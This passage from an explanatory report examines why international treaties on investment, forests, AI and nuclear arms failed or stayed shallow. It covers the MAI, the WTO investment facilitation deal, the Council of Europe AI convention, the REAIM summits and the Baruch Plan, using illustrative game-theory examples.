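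Countries where the campaign was weak would provide better evidence. If their governments were still making concessions in early 1998, the campaign probably prevented a treaty that would otherwise have passed. If they had stopped trying to reach a deal by 1997, the campaign mainly gave governments an occasion to end the talks. Cabinet papers and lobbying records could settle this, but the 1999 accounts had to rely on public documents and contacts with officials.

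The two causes worked together. Suppose the original treaty was worth 5 to a government, the exceptions reduced this to 2, and the campaign did political damage worth 3. The government would still gain 2 by signing if only one of these things happened, but would lose 1 if both did. The campaign also reduced the treaty's value directly, because negotiators added labour and environmental clauses partly in response to it, and these made the treaty less attractive to business. Weak demand seems to better explain why the talks were in trouble by 1997. Without the campaign, the OECD might well have finished with a weak treaty full of exceptions, since governments often sign treaties that require little of them.

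### Why developing countries signed bilateral treaties and resisted a common one

India, Egypt, Malaysia and Uganda were among the countries that resisted talks on a common investment treaty at a World Trade Organization (WTO) conference in Singapore in December 1996. Yet developing countries were signing many bilateral investment treaties at the time, often with stronger investor protections than they had accepted in any global forum.

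For decades rich countries had maintained that international law required prompt, adequate and effective compensation for expropriation. Developing countries used their majority in the UN General Assembly to reject this rule, most clearly in a 1974 charter that left compensation to the host state's own law. Many of the same governments then signed bilateral treaties that contained the rule. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman examined why they did so in *Why LDCs Sign Treaties That Hurt Them* (1998), where "LDCs" means less developed countries.

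Guzman argues that investors have reason to doubt a host government's promises. Before a firm builds a mine, the government has an incentive to promise good treatment. Once the firm has built the mine and cannot move it, the government may gain by raising taxes or seizing it. Investors anticipate this and stay away or demand better terms. A treaty with arbitration makes the promise believable, so a country that signs one can draw investment away from countries that have not.

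An example with invented numbers shows how this leads to a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries compete for ten projects. Each project is worth 4 to a host that can still change the terms, and 3 to a host that has signed a treaty. If both sign or neither does, each gets five projects. If only one signs, it gets nine.

| | B signs | B does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 15, 15 | 27, 4 |
| **A does not sign** | 4, 27 | 20, 20 |

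Each country does better by signing, whatever the other does, so both sign and end up with 15 instead of 20. They would vote against the rule when acting together in the General Assembly, but each would accept it when negotiating alone with a capital-exporting country. A country can do both without changing its mind about the rule.

The harm depends on the assumption that treaties only move investment between hosts. If the total rose from ten projects to fourteen because both countries signed, each would get 21 and be better off than with no treaties. Guzman accepted that the treaties could make investment more efficient worldwide, but expected developing countries as a group to lose because competition would pass the gains to investors.

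*Competing for Capital* (2006), by Zachary Elkins, Guzman and Beth Simmons, tested the competitive part of the argument on the spread of bilateral treaties between 1960 and 2000. In their estimates, two countries were more likely to sign in a given year if the host's competitors already had. Countries counted as competitors if they exported to the same markets, sold similar products or offered investors similar workforces and infrastructure. They found some evidence that outside pressure and learning from others' experience also contributed, and less evidence that governments were copying culturally similar countries. They took no position on whether the competition helped development.

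These results fit Guzman's account, but similar countries might also sign at similar times because they share advisers, policy fashions or a belief in foreign investment. In *When the Claim Hits* (2013), Lauge Poulsen and Emma Aisbett found that many developing countries slowed their signing only after an investor had brought a claim against them, which suggests that governments had not understood the risk when they signed. If so, the number of treaties overstates how much these states were knowingly willing to give up.

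Guzman's model also explains resistance in the 1970s better than resistance in the 1990s. Once both countries in the example have signed, a common treaty on the same terms would leave them with the 15 they already get. By 1996 many developing countries had several bilateral treaties, so they needed other reasons to refuse a common one. One reason was that proposals like the MAI would have added rights of entry for investors. Another was that governments had more bargaining power in bilateral talks, where they could choose their partners and ask each for something in return. That is harder when more than a hundred states must accept the same text.

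India still prefers to negotiate that way. In November 2026, its commerce secretary said the country seeks trade agreements with states that are potential investors, according to the Financial Express' *US trade deal awaits tariff clarity; India-EU FTA seen boosting FDI*. Business Standard's *India's new FTAs offer investors tariff predictability* reports that India obtained investment commitments of $100 billion over 15 years from the four-country European Free Trade Association and $20 billion from New Zealand.

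### Investment at the World Trade Organization

After the MAI collapsed, supporters of a common treaty turned to the WTO, which the European Commission had preferred from the start. France had also asked for a forum that included developing countries. Including them met one of the NGOs' objections but brought in the states least willing to accept the rules.

The WTO's members agreed at Doha in 2001 that negotiations on investment would require an explicit consensus on how to conduct them. At Cancún in September 2003, many African and other developing countries refused to start negotiating. The European Union, the main advocate, offered late in the meeting to drop investment, but the conference still collapsed. On 1 August 2004 the WTO's General Council removed investment from the Doha round of trade talks, along with competition policy and transparency in government purchasing. It kept a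 fourth proposed subject, simplifying customs procedures, and members concluded a treaty on it in 2013, which entered into force in 2017.

A narrower investment initiative began in 2017 and produced the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement. It asks governments to publish their rules, simplify their procedures and cooperate with investors. As Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal explain in *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation* (St. Martin News Network, 2026), the agreement excludes market access, investment protection and investors' right to sue states, and it leaves governments free to set their own investment policy. By June 2026 it had 131 participants, including 94 developing countries.

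The Investment Facilitation Agreement is plurilateral, so it binds only the members that join, but adding it to the WTO's rulebook requires every WTO member to consent. *The World Trade Organization Investment Facilitation Agreement*, from IISD, a Canadian research institute on sustainable development, counts a dozen formal requests in two years, which India, Turkey and South Africa blocked. South Africa dropped its objection in December 2025. IISD reports that Turkey did the same at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, leaving only India, which blocked the agreement again on 28 March. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) puts support for incorporating the agreement at a reported 165 of the 166 members.

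The next day the participants, then numbering 129, issued a declaration. China's commerce ministry described it in *Members Participating in the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement* as the start of the agreement's entry into force and implementation, with incorporation in the WTO still the aim. Until it is incorporated, the agreement remains outside the WTO's legal framework, which makes it harder to enforce.

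India argues that the WTO has no mandate to negotiate on investment, and that admitting agreements among groups of members would erode the organisation's founding principles. The Lowy Institute's *What is India's game at the WTO?* (2026) suggests that India may instead be seeking leverage in other disputes. India is less likely to be objecting to the substance of the text, since, as Sauvant and Aggarwal point out, it has already made many of the same reforms at home.

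In September 2026 India proposed safeguards under which the WTO might accept agreements of this kind. The Indian Express's *India sets terms to advance talks on WTO plurilateral deal* (2026) read this as a softening. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) was more cautious and expected the answer to take a long time. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028. At the end of November 2026 the WTO's director-general warned members that progress across the negotiations remained too slow (*Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial*, 2026).

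This impasse differs from the failure of the MAI because many states want the facilitation agreement. The consensus rule has kept it out of the WTO but hasn't stopped them from going ahead among themselves. However, negotiators had already removed nearly everything that divided governments in the 1990s. Barrett's observation that wide participation tends to weaken a treaty's terms applies here too.

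Bilateral treaties have made these omissions easier to accept. In December 2026 the Organization of Turkic States, which includes Turkey, Azerbaijan and several Central Asian countries, presented its own draft agreement on services and investment. Trend's *OTS presents draft agreement on facilitating trade in services and investment* quotes an official explaining that members already have bilateral treaties on investment protection, so the draft adds no new protection or ways to settle investors' disputes.

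### The forests convention

The 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development in Rio produced conventions on climate change and biological diversity. It was also supposed to produce one on forests. The Group of Seven had called in 1990 for a forest agreement by 1992, and the United States, Canada and European governments supported it. The conference instead adopted a list of principles whose official title begins "Non-legally binding authoritative statement".

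Malaysia and India led the opposition. They regarded forests as national resources and objected that rich countries had cleared much of their own forest and burned most of the fossil fuel, and now wanted poor countries to leave their forests standing. A country that stopped clearing land would give up timber, farmland and jobs, while the benefits to the climate and to biodiversity would go largely to others. Developing countries asked for compensation, but supporters of a convention offered little new money. Ozone negotiators had faced the same objection and answered it with a fund and a ten-year delay. They needed much less money because the CFC industry was small and substitutes were being developed.

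The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov studied why states formed no treaty on deforestation or coral reefs. In *Knowledge, Power, and Interests in Environmental Regime Formation* (2003), he distinguishes knowledge about a problem's extent, its causes and its consequences across borders. Governments had reasonably good information on how much forest was disappearing and why. They had much less agreed evidence that deforestation in one country harmed another, and much of the well-documented damage, such as soil erosion, was local. Without such evidence, a government cannot estimate what it would gain from other states' restraint, and that gain is its main reason to want a treaty. Dimitrov found a similar gap in knowledge about coral reefs.

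This explanation is persuasive for soil and water but less so for carbon, since scientists in 1992 already knew that clearing forests releases carbon dioxide, which warms the whole planet. But governments had a climate convention for carbon and a biodiversity convention for species. That left a separate forest treaty to cover largely the issues where international benefits were hardest to demonstrate.

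Some positions later changed. Malaysia came to support a convention, while the United States turned against it. Canada, a large timber exporter, remained the leading advocate and hoped that common standards would protect its products from boycotts. So the dispute was never simply between rich and poor countries, and the original opponents' objections cannot fully explain why there is still no treaty.

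The talks continued regardless. In 2000 governments created the United Nations Forum on Forests, which every UN member can attend and which has no power to make binding rules. *Hostage to Norms* (Dimitrov, 2005) argues that governments made the forum weak deliberately, because they felt obliged to be seen cooperating on a global environmental problem and wanted to do so without constraining anyone. In 2007 they agreed on another non-binding text. If Dimitrov is right, fifteen years of meetings after Rio are poor evidence that most participants wanted limits.

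### What the failed attempts have in common

In each case, governments had something else to rely on. Bilateral treaties protected investors where the risk was greatest, and the OECD codes covered much of the rest. The alternatives for forests were weaker. National laws, a trade agreement on tropical timber and private certification of wood did not stop deforestation, but governments could cite them as evidence that they were acting. A substitute can therefore reduce demand for a treaty without solving the problem, if it satisfies the governments whose consent the treaty needs.

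The costs also fell on groups that noticed them, while the gains were spread thinly or were uncertain. French film-makers and Malaysian loggers knew what they might lose. Companies that might one day invest abroad on slightly better terms had much less reason to lobby, as did people in distant countries who would benefit from a standing forest. Campaigners can also mobilise support for a treaty, but in the investment talks nearly all the public pressure came from opponents.

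The third shared feature is that no powerful state was willing to make the concessions or payments needed for agreement. The United States helped launch the MAI but could not settle its differences with Europe. The European Union wanted investment rules at the WTO but did not offer enough to persuade the countries that would have had to accept them. At Rio, rich countries wanted other countries' forests preserved but would not cover the cost. In the ozone negotiations, by contrast, the United States pressed for months for a strict rule that would also bind its own industry, and rich countries paid into a fund.

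These three conditions are not independent. A government with a good substitute has less reason to make concessions, and winning agreement takes larger concessions when the losers are concentrated and well organised. Three failures also cannot show that every successful treaty lacked these features. Of the three, willingness to make concessions is probably the best early test of demand, because it is visible during the negotiations. OECD ministers endorsed the treaty's aims in 1997 and again in 1998, but their governments' lists of exceptions showed more accurately what they would accept.

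## Why states often prefer voluntary commitments

Voluntary texts such as the 1992 forest principles let governments appear to act without having to change anything. But a government can also prefer a voluntary commitment that it intends to keep, because binding agreements have drawbacks.

### What binding form buys and what it costs

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal describe the trade-off between hard and soft law in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They consider an agreement softer when it is weaker in obligation, precision or delegation, so a vague treaty is partly soft even though it is binding.

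The main benefit of a binding agreement is credibility. A state that breaks a treaty risks countermeasures and damages its reputation with potential treaty partners. A ratification vote also shows partners that support extends beyond the ministers who negotiated the text. The treaty then binds the state whichever government is in office. If parliament has turned it into domestic law, officials and courts continue to apply it after an election, and a new government must act publicly to undo it.

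Negotiators take longer over a binding text because other states may later invoke any clause against their country, and ratification can add years. A binding agreement also requires governments to give up discretion, a loss that Abbott and Snidal call a sovereignty cost. The loss is greatest when outsiders can interpret the rules or when the rules affect national security. If the facts change, amending a treaty usually takes a new round of ratifications.

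Penalties for breaking a treaty are also partly wasteful. Guzman and Meyer (2010) point out in *International Soft Law* that a state loses reputation when it breaks a treaty, but no other state gains what it loses. Suppose each breach does net damage of 5, and a treaty adds a further loss of 4. If the states expect a breach 30% of the time under a voluntary text and 20% of the time under a treaty, the expected loss is 1.5 under the voluntary text and 1.8 under the treaty, so together they are better off without the treaty. If the treaty reduced the risk to 10%, its expected loss would be only 0.9. A treaty is therefore most useful when the threat of penalties changes what states do, and less useful when they are likely to break the rule anyway because circumstances have changed.

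### Rules for a technology that changes within months

Circumstances are especially likely to change if a technology gains new capabilities every few months. Suppose a treaty limits AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and takes four years to negotiate and ratify. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year, a developer could build an equally capable system with a sixteenth of that amount by the time the treaty takes effect. The limit would not cover systems with the capabilities that worried governments when they wrote it.

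Abbott and Snidal describe several ways to handle uncertainty. States can write precise rules but leave them voluntary, so they can see how the rules work before accepting an obligation. They can make the rules binding but vague, and settle the details later. Or they can let an institution adapt the rules as states learn more. The Montreal Protocol resembles this last option. Its parties can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, by a qualified majority if they can't reach consensus, and the new limits bind every party without another ratification.

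The third method best suits a fast-moving technology, but it also requires states to give up the most sovereignty, since it could bind a state to limits it voted against. Ozone negotiators could accept this because the treaty covered a short list of industrial chemicals. Governments would find it much harder to accept for a technology with military uses. A precise voluntary code avoids this problem and can change every year, but no state has to follow the new version.

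### The two-thirds rule in the US Senate

The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. In 2012 a convention on the rights of people with disabilities failed with 61 votes for and 38 against.

Presidents can avoid the rule. The NAFTA trade agreement passed the Senate in 1993 by the same margin, 61 to 38, and took effect because Congress handled it as ordinary legislation, which needs only a simple majority in each house. Presidents also conclude some agreements on their own authority. All three kinds of agreement can be equally binding under international law, but a president who acts alone has less domestic support to show other governments.

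The rule affects what American negotiators ask for. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, the final draft said that developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. The American delegation insisted on "should", because a new legal obligation would probably have required a Senate vote that the administration expected to lose. President Obama then joined the agreement without a Senate vote. The United States left in 2020 under President Trump, rejoined in 2021 under President Biden and left again in January 2026.

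Senate approval would have made the American commitment more convincing, though not permanent. Presidents have withdrawn from arms control treaties that the Senate had approved, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. A commitment can also work for a while without Senate approval. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear missiles and bombers in 1979, but after Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan, the Senate did not vote on it. Both governments still largely respected its limits until the United States exceeded them in 1986.

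The rule makes concessions to Washington risky for other countries. They may weaken a treaty to win American support, and the United States may still not ratify it.

### Clauses that let states leave

States can make a binding treaty less risky by limiting how long or how firmly it binds them. A withdrawal clause lets a member leave after giving notice. An escape clause lets it suspend some of its obligations without leaving. An expiry clause ends the treaty on a fixed date unless the parties renew it.

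The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied 234 agreements drawn at random from the United Nations' treaty collection and found that 70% have withdrawal provisions and 19% have escape clauses. Her 2016 book, *The Continent of International Law*, describes systematic patterns in how much notice a state must give and how soon it may leave, which suggests that negotiators think carefully about these terms. She argues that vague wording and reservations are also deliberate, and that states which use them still expect the agreement to influence behaviour.

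In an earlier paper, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos found that states use fixed terms more often when uncertainty is high and they are more averse to risk. They use fixed terms less often when negotiating is more burdensome, since a treaty that expires has to be negotiated again.

The option to leave a treaty can determine whether a state signs it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government sees a 70% chance that a limit on a technology will benefit the country by 2 units a year, and a 30% chance that the technology will develop in a way that makes the limit harm the country by 6 units a year. Over ten years, a permanent treaty has an expected value of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 60 = −4, so the government refuses. If it can leave after one bad year, the expected value is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 6 = 12.2, so it signs.

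The other members can also withdraw, however, and the calculation assumes that they stay. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the theory that withdrawal clauses attract members partly because they insure a state against others leaving. Long notice periods may help most, since they give the remaining members time to respond. Members will threaten to leave whenever the rules become inconvenient if leaving is easy, but if it is very hard, some states will not join and others will break the rules when compliance becomes too burdensome. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer notes that lawyers and political scientists had largely ignored withdrawal clauses, although they are pervasive in treaties. The right notice period depends on how quickly a state could gain an advantage by leaving, which could be within months for frontier AI, the most capable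 general-purpose systems.

### When compliance proves little

Lawyers have often been reassured by how well states comply with treaties. In the 1990s, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, the best-known members of the managerial school, argued that most breaches come from unclear rules or a lack of money and skilled staff, so parties should help violators before considering punishment. Downs, in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, says this school treats formal enforcement as almost irrelevant.

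Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that high compliance may show only that treaties ask for little. They measure the *depth* of an agreement by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. Suppose a country would build 100 missiles without a treaty. It would comply fully with a limit of 110 without changing its plans. If the limit is 60 and the country builds 75, it has broken the treaty but built 25 fewer missiles than it would have without one.

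A state usually has more to gain from cheating on a deep agreement than on a shallow one, so deterring it takes a larger penalty. Governments know this and often choose shallow agreements that they can keep without enforcement. Their good record of complying with these agreements therefore doesn't show that deeper ones would work without enforcement.

The argument is hard to test because a treaty's depth depends on what states would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Good compliance doesn't always mean that a treaty is shallow. Members of the Montreal Protocol often cut more than it required, partly because substitutes became cheaper. But the 1992 climate convention, which had perfect compliance and required no cuts, fits the argument made by Downs and colleagues. Compliance rates and ratification counts are therefore weak evidence of demand unless one knows what each state had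 to change.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on whether treaties change outcomes. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, an organisation that campaigns for global democracy, the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records. They found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects and combined the 82 higher-quality ones in a meta-analysis.

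*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects. The only exceptions were trade and finance treaties, which consistently did what states intended. Treaties that had an effect seemed to work through socialisation and norms more than through slower legal processes. Of the design choices open to negotiators, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make treaties in other fields more effective, and the brief recommends that negotiators use them.

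This is useful evidence against assuming that making an agreement binding is enough, but it doesn't show that voluntary commitments work better, since the review was about treaties. The 224 studies also cover only a small part of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence. Many such studies compare states that joined a treaty with states that did not, and those groups differ in other ways. The comparison can also miss a treaty's effect if states outside it change their behaviour too. States may accept strong enforcement mainly where they already expect to gain from keeping the rules, as in trade, which complicates the finding about enforcement. Adding the same penalties to a treaty that states want less might lead fewer to join.

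### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has produced the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. An expert committee recommended a binding treaty in 2021, and the member governments then authorised negotiators to draft one. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the drafting took two years. The member states, the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States but not China, took part. The Council's foreign ministers adopted the text in May 2024.

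The organisation and its European members wanted a binding text, and the European Commission and many civil society groups wanted it to cover private companies fully. According to press reports at the time, the United States, with some support from Britain and Canada, wanted the duties to apply mainly to public authorities. Under the compromise they reached, each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. It must also "address" the risks from other companies, either by applying the convention's duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures" of its own choosing.

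Governments made even larger concessions on security. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also exempts most research and development on systems not yet in use. The remaining duties are broadly worded and often require a party only to "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a state may already comply when it joins.

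The EU's ratification of the convention on 15 May 2026 shows that a party may have to change little. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU then declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act, which it had passed in 2024. The Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, records that Norway chose to apply the convention's duties to private companies, while Ukraine chose other appropriate measures.

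On 23 October 2026, Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories to the convention, and only the EU had ratified it. The convention was not in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. It takes effect a little over three months after the fifth. The EU is not a Council member, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from the 15 Council members that have signed, none of which belongs to the EU. They include Britain and Norway, which signed on the first day, 5 September 2024. The United States also signed that day and has not ratified.

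Two years is a normal time for ratification, so the delay is not strong evidence that these governments have changed their minds. But the convention illustrates the depth problem. European governments got a binding treaty by accepting weak duties on companies and none on defence. These concessions secured the United States' signature, but it is still not a party. Later protocols could deepen the treaty, as they did with the ozone convention. For now, the EU's commitment mostly makes its existing law somewhat harder to abandon.

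### The military AI summits

The convention excludes defence, which left military AI to other forums, including the slow Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produce only voluntary documents. If legal obligation were the main obstacle, the major powers should have found these documents easy to support. Figures from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, show that they did at first.

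| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 by July 2026 | No | No |

Eighty-five states attended the meeting in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, and about a third endorsed the document there. More joined later, but Spain's list of 45 endorsing states is still well below the total for Seoul. The list includes three nuclear-armed states, Britain, France and Pakistan.

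A commission set up by the summit process had made, as its most demanding proposal, a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The document left out that proposal, along with the commission's proposals for a permanent dialogue and a network of experts. RSIS attributes the omission of the binding agreement to nuclear-armed states' reluctance to accept any conditions on their arsenals. In 2025, all of these states had voted against or abstained on a UN General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons.

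The RSIS analysis treats endorsements as a measure of support for limits on military AI. This is reasonable for the long-term trend but less so for a single summit. In the Reuters report *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026), several delegates said that tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Some of the missing endorsements may therefore reflect those tensions rather than views on military AI. Still, the United States and China both declined to endorse a text that would have placed no legal duty on them. Their refusal is fairly good evidence that they would not currently accept a treaty with the same content.

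### A step towards a treaty or a way to avoid one

Supporters of voluntary commitments often present them as a first step toward binding rules. Gruchalla-Wesierski argues in *A Framework for Understanding "Soft Law"* that soft law tends to harden through use. In the pesticide trade, for example, two UN bodies introduced a voluntary procedure in 1989 under which exporters would not ship certain banned or severely restricted chemicals to a country that had refused them. Governments and companies found it workable over several years, and in 1998 governments made it binding in the Rotterdam Convention, which entered into force in 2004.

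Trying out a voluntary code can increase demand for a treaty because states learn from experience what compliance costs. States that follow the code may also want a treaty that requires their competitors to follow it. But such a treaty can be shallow in the sense of Downs and colleagues, requiring only what its members already do. In that case, it mainly binds the states that had ignored the code and makes it harder for the rest to stop following it.

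Critics think governments often adopt voluntary texts instead of treaties, as they did for forests. A government under pressure can point to a declaration as proof that it has acted, and campaigners lose their best argument for a negotiating mandate. Shaffer and Pollack add in *Hard v. Soft Law* that voluntary and binding rules can work against each other. A state that dislikes an existing treaty can promote a voluntary text with different content in another forum, then cite that text when the two conflict.

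Both views describe real cases. The voluntary pesticide procedure set out exactly what exporters should do, importing countries could see whether they had done it, and those whose behaviour had to change took part. The forest principles were weaker in all three respects. The REAIM documents are closer to the forest principles because their wording is general, there is no agreed procedure for checking what endorsers do, and the two leading military powers have dropped out.

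## Rivalry, technological leads and the problem of checking compliance

A state that leads in a military technology may refuse a limit that would leave every state better off, because its rival would gain more. The political scientist Joseph Grieco put this in a formula in 1988. If a treaty brings a state a gain of *V* and its rival a gain of *W*, the state values the treaty at *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *k* is how much it minds the rival gaining more. In an invented example, a treaty would save the leader 2 in military spending and the follower 6. If *k* is 0.4, the leader values the treaty at 0.4 and signs. If *k* is 0.6, it values the treaty at −0.4 and refuses, even though signing would save it money. Presumably *k* is higher between states that might fight each other than between allies.

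Whether the leader accepts a treaty also depends on how long it expects to stay ahead. Suppose two rivals plan ten years ahead. Racing lowers each side's payoff by 3 a year, while the lead raises the leader's payoff by 5 a year and lowers the follower's by 5. If the race continues and the follower draws level after *n* years, the leader ends up with 5*n* − 30 and the follower with −5*n* − 30. A treaty with equal limits would end the lead at once and give each side 0. A freeze would keep the leader ahead for all ten years, giving it 50 and the follower −50. The leader always prefers a freeze to racing, and the follower always prefers equal limits to racing, but whether each would accept the other's preferred treaty depends on *n*.

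| Years until the follower draws level | Leader's view of equal limits | Follower's view of a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Accepts | Refuses |
| 5 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 8 | Refuses | Accepts |

A leader becomes willing to accept equal limits as its lead shrinks, but it wants a freeze that would preserve its lead at any time. If both sides expect the lead to last the same number of years, both can accept at least one of these treaties. But if the leader expects it to last eight years and the follower expects two, the leader refuses equal limits, the follower refuses a freeze, and they race to develop the technology.

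The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was roughly a freeze, fixing the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Governments have also used treaties to improve their position. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) lists three purposes of arms control, which are advantage, disarmament and stability, and argues that the Nixon administration pursued several of them at once in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

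### The American offer of 1946

On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as the US representative, told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that its members had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Only the United States had atomic bombs, and Baruch was offering to give them up.

His plan was based on a report completed in March by a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer among its consultants. The committee thought inspections alone would not be enough, so it proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant with military uses. The authority would spread the plants across several countries, so that no state would gain too much if the system collapsed. States could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which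 was supposed to be useless for bombs, but denaturing turned out not to work.

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Acheson-Lilienthal report relied on transparency and cooperation for enforcement instead of immediate punishment. Baruch wanted swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no Security Council veto on atomic matters. His plan also left mining and refining to private companies. Five days after he presented it, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the negotiations, compares the two plans.

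| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet atomic resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up at the end of the process | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Oversight | An international authority | Two committees under the Security Council |
| Violations | Swift punishment without a veto | Penalties under each state's own law, with the veto kept |

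The order of the steps mattered a great deal. Under the American plan, the United States could have quit after the survey, still holding its bombs and knowing where the Soviet mines and plants were. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The plan required it to give up both at the start. *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the transition. The Soviet order had the opposite defect, since the United States would have disarmed before it could be confident that nobody else was building a bomb.

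Soviet leaders had other reasons to object. Inspectors could identify targets for an attack, and foreigners travelling around the country might destabilise the regime. A Soviet physicist who advised the delegation expected any controlling body to be American in practice. The veto also protected Moscow in a United Nations where the United States and its allies had a majority. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war. But Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he had little room to compromise.

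In December 1946 ten members voted for his plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

### Whether either side wanted agreement

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Historians believe Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control. After August 1945 he had committed himself to building a bomb, and he hoped the talks would reveal more about the American programme. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

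American interest was more genuine at first. Truman seems to have been attracted to international control until he decided that concessions would not moderate Soviet policy. Baruch's team thought their plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and preferred no deal to a weaker one because they expected the country to dominate atomic weapons for decades.

That expectation came largely from General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project. He usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years. He believed this partly because the United States was secretly buying up the world's high-grade uranium, a fact he could not share with the people he was advising. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet economy was about fourteen times the cost of the American project,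 by a calculation that Zaidi and Dafoe credit to Carl Shulman. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

The two governments were therefore close to the worst case in the example. American officials expected a long lead and saw little reason to give it up, and Stalin saw little reason to accept a freeze because he expected to catch up. A better estimate of the American lead might have made Washington more flexible, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better information would have been enough. They think the failure had several causes, each sufficient on its own, including conflicts over Europe and the difficulty of inspecting the Soviet Union at all. They have less evidence on Soviet motives than on American ones, so it is harder to say whether Stalin would have refused a more generous offer. Governments face the same uncertainty about how long a lead in AI will last, with the United States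 and China as the main rivals.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the 1960s both superpowers had large nuclear arsenals, and neither wanted other countries to build one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, preserved their lead over other countries. States that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons. All other members promised never to acquire any and agreed to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their civilian nuclear programmes.

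In return, the treaty promised these members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties undertook to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The leaders gave up little by making these concessions, because reactors were an export business and the disarmament article has no deadline. The world's stockpile grew from roughly 40,000 warheads in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986.

Most of the states that accepted the freeze were far from building a bomb and gained from knowing that their neighbours would not build one either. Some were allies that the United States had promised to defend. Scholars disagree about how much the superpowers coerced the other states and how much those states won concessions from them. States also worried about commercial rivals. In 1967, West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, and the United States and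 Britain offered to open their own civilian plants to inspectors so that their firms would share the burden. India, Pakistan and Israel were among the states that stayed out, and all three built nuclear weapons. This fits the example, in which a follower that expects to catch up soon refuses a freeze.

The superpowers therefore strongly wanted to limit other states but had little interest in limiting themselves. They got a treaty because enough other states wanted limits on one another.

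### When inspections reveal too much

Rivals who both want limits still need to know whether the other side is keeping them. They seldom let inspectors in, even though inspections cost far less than an arms race. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) uses a model to explain why.

In the model, state A rewards state B for not arming. In each period, B can secretly invest in new arms at a cost of *k*, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ. A stops the reward if it detects an attempt, or once B has the new arms, which soon become known. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, B keeps the deal if

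(λ + τ(1 − λ))*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*,

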